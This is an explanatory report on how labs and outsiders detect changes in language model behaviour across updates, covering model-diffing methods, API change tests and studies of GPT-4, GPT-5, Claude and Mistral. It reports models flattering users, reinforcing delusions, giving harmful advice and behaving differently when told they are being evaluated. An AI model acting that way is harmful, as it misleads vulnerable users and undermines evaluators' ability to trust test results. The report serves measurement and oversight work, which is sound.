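One of Pope and colleagues' prompt sets produces one proposal for each of its 135 groups. If the two versions were identical, about seven proposals would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. The procedure therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are not real (the false discovery rate).

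The method sorts the M proposals from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong by chance. It compares the p-value in position i with the limit (i/M) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the lab will accept. It then finds the last position where the p-value is within its limit, and reports that proposal and all those before it. The table shows an invented example with eight proposals and q = 0.05.

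| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0188 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0250 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0313 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.220 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.0438 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.0500 | No | No |

The last p-value within its limit is in position 4, so the lab reports four differences, including the one in position 3, whose p-value exceeds its limit. Without correction, the lab would have reported five. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which sets the limit at 0.05/8 for every p-value, would have left only one.

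A description is validated if it helps the scorer tell the versions apart, but Pope and colleagues point out that this doesn't make every clause of it true. A description such as "the new version is warmer, uses more lists and invents more references" could pass even if only the part about lists were true. A lab that cares about the references has to test the claim about them separately.

The p-values are also calculated as if every answer were independent. One of the prompt sets has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues generated between 20 and 100 answers to each. The answers are therefore clustered by question, and the uncertainty on that set is probably larger than the p-values imply.

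### Planted changes and real ones

Pope and colleagues tested the procedure on changes they had made themselves. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to answer like a person with one of 36 traits, such as believing in Hinduism or wanting to be popular. They then compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction, using only the 35 groups of prompts about other traits. In the Hinduism test, one prompt asked whether the model would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary model cited current science, while the changed one talked about the Vedas and dharma. From answers like these, GPT-5 proposed that the changed model "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens".

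Pope and colleagues ran the test four times for each trait, and every run recovered the trait from at least one group. One match in 35 is an easy standard to meet, especially as the language model that judged the matches agreed with one human rater only 77 per cent of the time and with another only 83 per cent. The average is more informative, with the test recovering the trait from 65 per cent of the unrelated groups. This share ranged from 88 per cent for wanting to influence the world to 10 per cent for opposing LGBTQ rights, a stance the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

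The average AUC was 0.94 for personas planted by prompting, which are larger changes than most product updates. Detecting subtle changes takes far more data. A single test with 80 per cent power needs about 200 scored answers to detect an AUC of 0.60 and about 20,600 to detect 0.51, according to Pope and colleagues' planning formula.

They also tried three changes to the weights of small open models. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Knowledge editing altered ten facts stored in another Llama model. Unlearning removed a third model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposed differences passed the test, averaged over three runs.

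| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 proposals) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The 108 validated descriptions cover fewer than 108 separate changes, because many groups revealed the same ones. A language model summarised the overlapping descriptions into a few themes, which did not go through the statistical test. The distilled model stayed on topic more, reasoned step by step and more often favoured human oversight.

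As a side effect of knowledge editing, the model often presented entertainers as political figures connected with the USSR or Albania. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question, so that edit had probably spread to unrelated prompts. A conventional yes-or-no test on the same statements about personality and values showed an average change of only about 1.5 percentage points per category.

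The number of validated differences is not a reliable measure of how much a model changed. For knowledge editing, the first figure in the table had a standard deviation of 12 between runs. Changing the scoring model had an even larger effect. An average of 29 proposals per prompt set passed for knowledge editing with the usual scorer, compared with 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. However, distillation caused the most differences and unlearning the fewest with all three scorers that Pope and colleagues tried.

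The procedure is cheap enough to run on every update. Writing and testing 135 proposals cost roughly $12, or about $0.09 each, not counting the cost of generating the answers.

### Comparing methods on real user prompts

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of model diffing, which means finding differences between models. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested the proposed differences on 500 held-out prompts.

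In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software groups similar items from all the lists, and the language model summarises each group in a phrase such as "provides short and concise answers". The method keeps a group only if the language model attributed the behaviour to the same version in at least 65 per cent of the items.

The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how to use these features to compare texts. The researchers fed each version's answers into a separate "reader" model and counted how many activated each feature.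 A language model then described the features whose counts differed most. The method needs access only to the reader's internal activity, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model whose weights they don't have.

Kempf and colleagues judged the proposals by five measures:

- Frequency is the share of held-out prompts on which the described behaviour distinguishes the two answers.
- Accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the proposal names the right version.
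- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the difference would matter if it were real.
- Abstraction is a rating from 1 to 5, from single words or symbols up to general ways of behaving.
- Acceptance rate is the share of proposals that an LLM judge confirms on the answers that produced them.

Reporting frequency and accuracy separately is more informative than reporting only the net difference. A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts, always in the new version, produces a net difference of 10 points. So does one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the new version only 55 per cent of the time. Users might notice the rare, consistent behaviour and miss the common one.

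The autoencoder and language-model methods performed similarly on frequency, accuracy and interestingness. The language model's proposals were more abstract and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that the autoencoder method revealed larger differences than language models did, at between an eighth and half of the cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved language-model method, which may explain why they saw no such advantage.

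The comparison closest to an unversioned update was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview released under the same model name. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version. LaTeX equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Google had not documented either change. But differences between real releases seem harder to describe reliably. The average accuracy of the proposals was 63 per cent for the language model and 72 per cent for the autoencoder, compared with over 87 per cent for models that the researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently.

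One of the fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial advice. The proposal that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of the 500 prompts). With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy is 82 to 100 per cent. A harmful change may well be this infrequent, so a lab shouldn't rank differences by frequency alone.

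These methods can also detect a change in the system prompt. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to programming tasks that showed structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points. They also compared generations of OpenAI models and found that personalised offers of follow-up help began with GPT-4.1.

### Connecting differences to preferences and errors

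*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) tries to find both how models differ and which of those differences users like. A language model proposes scales such as "formal to friendly", and two LLM judges decide which answer in each pair is further along each scale. The system drops scales on which the judges disagree too much or the models barely differ, then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

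Using votes from Chatbot Arena, VibeCheck found that Llama 3 70B was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Scores on these traits correctly identified the model behind an answer 80 per cent of the time, but predicted the voter's choice only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A ready-made list of ten traits predicted votes about as well. The traits that distinguish two models may therefore have little to do with why people prefer one of them.

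VibeCheck also missed a serious difference when Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. It found most of the contrasts that human annotators had noted, but not that ChatGPT may invent facts. A language model that can't recognise invented references won't propose them as a difference.

When tasks have known answers, a lab can look for groups of prompts on which the new version makes more mistakes. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for six updates to commercial services, three to image labelling services and three to language models. Software grouped similar examples on which the old and new versions performed differently, and people checked and corrected the descriptions of the groups. Five of the six updates improved the overall score, but performance fell significantly on 63 groups. For example, Google's image service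 became 17.7 points less accurate at recognising people in black-and-white pictures. An update to GPT-3 improved 21.2 per cent of its answers and made 14 per cent worse, which the small rise in its average score would not have revealed.

### What a difference report could look like

A lab could combine these methods in a short report published with each unversioned update. In the invented example below, the lab uses one batch of prompts to propose differences and another to test them. It then measures the size of the differences on a further 2,000 prompts, because those that pass a test tend to look larger in that test than they are.

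| Difference in the new version | Where it appears (prompts) | Old | New | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends by offering more help | All prompts (2,000) | 31% | 44% | +13 (+11 to +15) |
| Explains code before showing it | Programming (300) | 48% | 33% | −15 (−21 to −9) |
| Leaves out advice to see a doctor | Symptoms (180) | 22% | 34% | +12 (+5 to +19) |
| Corrects a false assumption | Questions containing one (90) | 63% | 54% | −9 (−20 to +2) |

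Such a table would give users the description of changed behaviour that OpenAI's August 2024 announcement lacked. It would also help the lab decide whether to launch. The offers of help are a matter of taste, but a doctor should review the answers about symptoms before the launch. The last difference passed the earlier test, but its new interval includes zero. The lab should collect more questions of that kind before dismissing the difference, and about 430 would narrow the interval to 5 points either side.

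The report should also include a null test that compares the old version with itself. If this test produces several "validated" differences, something is wrong with the procedure. Because LLM judges have biases, people should check a sample of the labels behind each row.

### What these comparisons miss

Rare behaviours can be easy to miss. If an update causes a behaviour in one answer per thousand, a language model that reads 20 of the new answers has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. Even then, it may leave a single example out of its description.

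Short tests can also miss differences. Pope and colleagues tested single exchanges and cut the answers off at 112 tokens, roughly 80 words. This saved money, but it hid the ends of longer answers, where a model might add a warning or an offer of help. Single exchanges also wouldn't reveal a model that gradually starts to agree with a user's delusions over fifty messages.

The comparison also can't reveal a change that none of the prompts bring out. In the unlearning experiment, 135 groups of statements about personality and values produced no validated differences, while sentence-completion prompts showed that the model had become vaguer and less accurate. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to assume its user was a woman. It made this assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but neither method found the change using the WildChat prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000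 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those, both the trained and original models made the assumption in fewer than 7 per cent of answers. A sample with few requests for an opinion on the user's own plans might likewise miss the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update.

A lab that has both sets of weights can compare more than the models' answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions assign to possible next tokens, which can shift even when the answers look the same. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares features of the models' internal activity. Neither approach is certain to find a change that matters. A simpler comparison of probabilities by Kempf and colleagues mostly found differences in formatting and minor wording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on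 models' internal workings, warns that when internal features are compared, one that training has only rearranged can look new. The lab would still have to check whether the model's answers had changed.

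## Measuring from outside: one model name tested at two dates

A lab can compare two versions of a model because it has both, but an outsider usually has only the version currently offered under that name and any answers saved earlier. The outsider is therefore comparing answers from two dates, and anything else that changed between those dates can look like a change in the model.

The simplest check is whether the model's output distribution (the probability of each possible answer) has changed. This doesn't require defining any behaviour, and recent tests cost very little.

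### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a one-letter prompt and one token of output. For each token, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20. A candidate with a probability of 60 per cent has a log probability of −0.51. These numbers carry much more information than the token itself, which shows only the candidate the software happened to pick.

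The test has five steps:

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" N times and saves the log probabilities for the first token of each answer.
2. At a later date, the tester does the same again.
3. Some tokens appear on the list of candidates in one answer but not in another. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list, so the tester gives it that token's value.
4. For each token i, the tester calculates the average log probability in the first batch, āᵢ, and in the second, b̄ᵢ. The test statistic is the average gap over all k tokens: S = (1/k) × Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
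5. The tester shuffles the 2N answers into two random groups many times and recalculates S each time. The share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.40 and −2.30 in the first batch and −0.62, −1.25 and −2.33 in the second. The gaps are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is 0.004.

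The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Servers process several users' requests together and spread them over different processors, and both slightly alter the arithmetic.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. With ten answers on each side of each comparison, the AUC for telling altered copies from unchanged models was 0.915. A test using 100 algebra questions had a lower AUC, 0.878, and running it hourly for a year would cost $332 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 14 cents for the one-letter test.

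The one-letter test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Such training typically changes all of a model's weights a little, so it also shifts the answer to an unrelated prompt. The test was much worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

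### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one of ten providers. At that rate, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would have raised about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly answers with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

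They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven of the providers. The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, which works out to about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the published weights and check what the model should do.

The changes remain "suspected" because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

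OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years. The average rate would have produced about six, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 0.3 per cent if changes happen independently. OpenAI's API therefore seems to have been more stable than most, at least against changes large enough to pass the strict rule. But its endpoints included fixed snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had no reason to change, so the result doesn't extend to the models in ChatGPT.

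Most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) proposed a test that works on ordinary answers in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects several answers to each of a set of prompts on both occasions, and measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by the share of positions at which they match. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as closely as it resembles another old one. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

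(average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

If two old answers match at 30 per cent of positions, two new answers match at 30 per cent, and an old and a new answer match at 24 per cent, the statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.24) = 0.12. Shuffling the answers shows how often chance would produce a value that large. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published.

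The method needs many answers to detect small changes. Its AUC on the 290 altered copies was only 0.670 with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt. Hourly testing would cost $146 a year.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut the cost of text-only testing to about a thirtieth by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. They then set the temperature close to zero. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between the scores the model gives them. At a temperature of 1, an update that moves d from 0 to 0.02 changes the split from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update changes the split to 88:12, which a few dozen answers are enough to detect.

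Such prompts are common. The tester sends each random input three times and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial models, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method performed about as well as log-probability tracking on the altered copies, and the study also applied it to 131 live endpoints.

Another approach uses the fact that language models have favourites. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, each model prefers some options, and the preferences differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions and 250 requests to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises, at a cost of less than five cents. They compare the reseller's answers with those from the official endpoint, calculate a p-value pⱼ for each question and combine the J values as

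p = 1/2 − arctan(t)/π, where t = (1/J) × Σ tan((1/2 − pⱼ)π).

The formula gives most weight to small p-values. If four questions show no clear difference (p = 0.5 each) and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.005. In principle, a tester could also compare an endpoint with its own saved answers from an earlier date. Miao and colleagues warn that a different system prompt or sampling setting can make the test report a difference even if the model is the same.

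### An alarm without a description

Users can't tell from a positive result on these tests what to expect. At one of Chutes' endpoints, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, but it still counted as one of the 37. New hardware can also trigger a positive result, as can a single step of fine-tuning that no user would notice. An update that made a model flatter people twice as often might produce a smaller value of S than any of these, because the probabilities that follow the letter "x" have no known relation to flattery.

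The tests can also miss changes that users would notice. If a provider made answers shorter at busy times by raising the probability of stopping, the first token might be unaffected.

*You've Changed* comes slightly closer to describing what changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) have a model write hundreds of invented reviews and news stories, then measure features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they compare the old and new texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of the old texts but 55 per cent of the new ones score below some level of positivity, the gap at that level is 15 percentage points. A significant result at least shows which feature changed. But the study mostly compared different models, such as OpenAI's text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003, which are much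 less alike than two versions of one chatbot.

Chauvin and colleagues recommend their test as a first stage that is cheap enough to run all the time. Whenever it raises an alarm, they recommend a closer investigation, which has to measure behaviour.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In one task, they asked the model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

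Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always "not prime". Their results suggest that neither snapshot was checking whether the numbers were prime, and that only the default guess had changed.

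Measured accuracy depends on the mix of primes and composites in the test. Suppose a model labels a fraction *a* of the primes and a fraction *b* of the composites "prime". Its accuracy is *a* on primes and (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 on an equal mix of the two. If an update turns a model that always answers "prime" into one that never does, *a* and *b* both fall from 1 to 0. Accuracy on primes then drops from 100 per cent to zero, but accuracy on the equal mix stays at 50 per cent.

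Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the study to include 500 composites. On the mixture, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The June figure is what guessing would give, but the March figure is far higher, so the March snapshot must have been doing more than repeating one answer. Accuracy fell partly because the June snapshot often did not follow the instruction to think step by step and gave only a verdict. This is a change in behaviour, and to show that the model had lost the capability, a tester would have to get the June snapshot to write out its working and find that it still failed.

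The study's programming test has the same ambiguity. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code and the test didn't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test also didn't check whether the code was correct. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 became worse at programming, but a product that ran its answers unedited would still have broken in June.

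### The same model in the chat window and through the API

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could run both snapshots because OpenAI offered them under separate names. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied models behind aliases, testing them both in the chat window that people use and through the API. They chose 14 opening messages, such as suspicions about vaccine contracts and remarks from a person who has slept two hours and feels that elevators respond to their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both settings, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every chat window message by hand.

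Two assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
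|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

OpenAI's documentation presents the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest as the models used in ChatGPT. But for GPT-4o, the API gave much worse results than the chat window. If we treat the conversations as independent samples, the difference in negative behaviours is about 2.7 standard errors. For GPT-5, the difference is 0.4 standard errors for negative behaviours and 1.8 for positive behaviours, and both could be due to chance.

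Routing may explain part of the GPT-4o result. ChatGPT was routing some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o at the time, and Kirgis and colleagues note that nothing suggests the API did the same. Some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the chat window may therefore have come from GPT-5. The pattern across topics fits this explanation. GPT-4o in the chat window showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania and psychosis, which are likely to look like acute distress. Negative behaviour dominated in all five conversations about conspiracies. One assistant also noted a conversation in which the model recommended professional help early on, then suddenly began to escalate after about the seventh turn. This doesn't prove that another model was answering, but it shows why an API test can give the wrong picture of a chat product.

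The two human graders often disagreed about individual replies, and their scores correlated at only 0.41 across all behaviours. Agreement was good for suggestions of outside help (0.68), poor for sycophancy (0.21) and almost absent for harmful advice (0.09). Sometimes one grader chose "escalation" or "harmful advice" where the other chose "reinforcing delusions", which explains why they agreed better on total positive and negative scores (0.52). GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, agreed with each human more than the humans agreed with each other.

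Such disagreement matters less for an average over 280 replies than for a single reply, unless the errors favour one model. Some bias is possible, because an assistant who pasted messages into ChatGPT knew which model was replying. But Kirgis and colleagues found that the main results held whether they used GPT-5's grades or those of either human. The differences in delusion reinforcement and outside help are therefore fairly secure, but the finer comparisons of sycophancy are less so.

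### Was the change in GPT-5 silent?

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025. They borrowed the method from SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had tested the same two aliases in mid-August, so they could compare the dates on the same 14 opening messages. GPT-4o had hardly changed. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest had shown about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October it showed far more positive than negative. (The size of the October lead depends on the grader. The human scores in the table give a ratio of 2.6 to 1, while GPT-5's grades put it much higher.)

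Kirgis and colleagues present this as evidence that a model can change drastically while its name, version and interface stay the same, and they warn that many updates are unannounced. A reversal this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 14 conversations per date. But this change may have been announced. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant that was meant to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world help. In the October test, calming things down and suggesting outside help were GPT-5's two strongest positive behaviours through the API. The study's accompanying timeline of ChatGPT's development doesn't list this update.

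Connecting the announcement to the reversal would require knowing the exact date of the October test and whether the alias received the update. "Early October" could mean before or after 3 October, and the update only began to roll out that day. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the snapshot used in ChatGPT, which suggests that the alias did receive the update. But OpenAI mentioned only ChatGPT users in the release note, whereas it named both ChatGPT and the API in the notes for the February and May 2026 updates. In the addendum it published on 27 October 2025, it also mentioned only ChatGPT's default model.

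If the alias received the update before the test, OpenAI had publicly announced the change, though a developer reading that note would not have known that it applied to the API. If the test came first, or the alias was updated late, the model must have changed earlier and for another reason. GPT-5 scored similarly in the chat window and through the API, which is weak evidence that the alias was up to date, but the scores would also be similar if neither had yet received the update.

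Differences in procedure are a third possibility, since different people ran the tests in August and October. The simulated user was itself an open-weight model, which the October testers reached through OpenRouter, and the log-probability study found that open-weight models there do change. A slightly calmer simulated user would have made every model look better. GPT-4o's steady results are good evidence against this, because the same simulated user spoke to both models, but they don't rule it out. GPT-4o reinforced delusions so readily that it might have done so with a calmer user too, while GPT-5 might have responded to the difference.

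The announced update is probably the best explanation, because it matches the direction and approximate date of the change and the particular behaviours that improved. It also fits the large improvement that OpenAI itself measured on conversations with signs of delusion or mania. Even so, anyone who relied on the August result in October would have been badly wrong about the model.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

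An alias is meant to be switched to newer models, but Anthropic tells developers that it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, though the surrounding system, such as its router and safety classifiers, may produce "minor differences". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found some differences that were more than minor. Huang asks models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, to separate their opinions from habits such as favouring the option printed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered matched questions in June and again in August, in 768 trials overall.

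With the model's reasoning turned off, the effect of option order fell by about half between June and August, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" was −0.273 on both dates, so an overall bias score could easily have hidden the change. The model also began to refuse two questions about animals that it had previously answered. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned in 59 per cent of the June trials and none of the August ones.

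The estimate for the order effect comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons gave similar falls of 41 to 48 per cent. For comparison, Huang repeated identical prompts to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, and 97.5 to 98.8 per cent of the answers stayed the same. Something about the service had therefore probably changed, but Huang found no notice of a change and could not identify the cause.

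Testing at only two dates can also mislead if the model changes temporarily. Vasilyev (2026) avoided this in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* by testing five chatbot set-ups twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through the ordinary chat interface. Each time, the chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms. They also gave a confidence rating and a short comment.

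On 27 September, the French company Mistral's chatbot changed. Its comments on the presidents' actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, its confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and the average size of its scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.2 to 2.5. On every day after the change, the comments were longer and the confidence lower than on any day before it. Because the measurements were daily, Vasilyev could show that the change happened in a single step, on the day Mistral moved the account to a new interface.

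Mistral had announced in its release notes that it would move users in stages from 14 September, so the change had a documented cause. But its documentation listed the models behind the old "Think" mode and not the one behind the new mode. In the chat window, the main sign of the change on the first day was that "incognito" mode had become "Temporary chat".

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, gave more neutral scores on five days between 15 and 21 September, then returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The share of presidential actions that it scored as zero rose to 8 per cent at one effort setting and 14 per cent at the other, compared with at most 2.5 per cent on other days. Vasilyev chose these five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast, but a comparison of all days before the release with all days after it also found significant differences in 11 of 12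 measures. The cause of the change is unknown.

A tester who chose one random day that month had a one-in-six chance of testing during this episode. If that test was the "before" measurement, a later one would have made Opus 5 seem to have become more opinionated, although for most of the month it had not changed. Two easy safeguards are testing on several days around each date and including a model that shouldn't have changed, as the SpiralBench comparison did with GPT-4o, whose results stayed steady.

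### What a lab can do that outsiders can't

OpenAI could settle the question about GPT-5 in an afternoon. If it kept the August and October snapshots, it could run both with the same simulated user, judge and opening messages. The test date would then not affect the comparison, and neither would any change in Kimi K2 or OpenRouter. OpenAI could also compare repeated runs of each snapshot to measure the noise, and look up which snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of the test.

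A lab can also examine real users' conversations with its model. Subject to its privacy rules, OpenAI can see what people slipping into delusion write and how often the behaviour occurs outside a test. Kirgis and colleagues had to guess what such a person would write, and they acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated their simulated user against real conversations.

Finally, a lab can run an A/B test, but an outsider who sees complaints double after an update has no group of users still on the old version for comparison.

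These advantages depend on what the lab has kept. Huang's results suggest that saving the weights isn't enough, because behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed. To reproduce what users saw in June, Anthropic would also need a record of the router, safety classifiers and sampling software that were running then.

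## Why detailed benchmarks of behaviour change are hard to build

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare results across models and dates. In August 2024 OpenAI had many benchmarks for subjects like mathematics and coding, but none that measured how much more or less the model flattered, hedged or refused after each update, and in which kinds of conversation. Several obstacles make such a benchmark hard to build, though each has at least a partial remedy.

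### The right amount of a behaviour

Most behaviours have no obviously better direction, unlike scores on a mathematics test, where higher is better. A model can use too many lists or too few, and can be too cautious or too bold. Even for sycophancy, which nobody asks for more of, researchers disagree about what to count. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the existing measures and found that none explicitly assessed how people perceive the behaviour. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) have since offered a measure in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which they validated with the methods psychologists use to check questionnaires.

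Counting how often a model agrees with users doesn't measure sycophancy, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an LLM judge to decide whether each claim a user makes is valid, false, contested or impossible to check. The judge then places the model's response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

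Preference data need to be read differently depending on whether the user's claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent, a gap of about 9 points. The gap was 14 points where the user had made a valid factual claim, so part of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for being correctly told that one is right. But it was 23 points where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, and agreeing with those claims was a fault.

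A lower sycophancy score can also be a bad sign. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was wrong for half of the questions, which the model had got right, and right for the other half, which the model had got wrong.

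Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and the trustworthy source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time, a gap of 6 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent, a gap of 20 points. Sonnet 5 gave in to users far too easily, but it distinguished more between the two kinds of source. A test of deference to users alone would clearly favour Opus 5 and miss this difference. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions against deferring to the user, models also became less willing to accept the source's answer.

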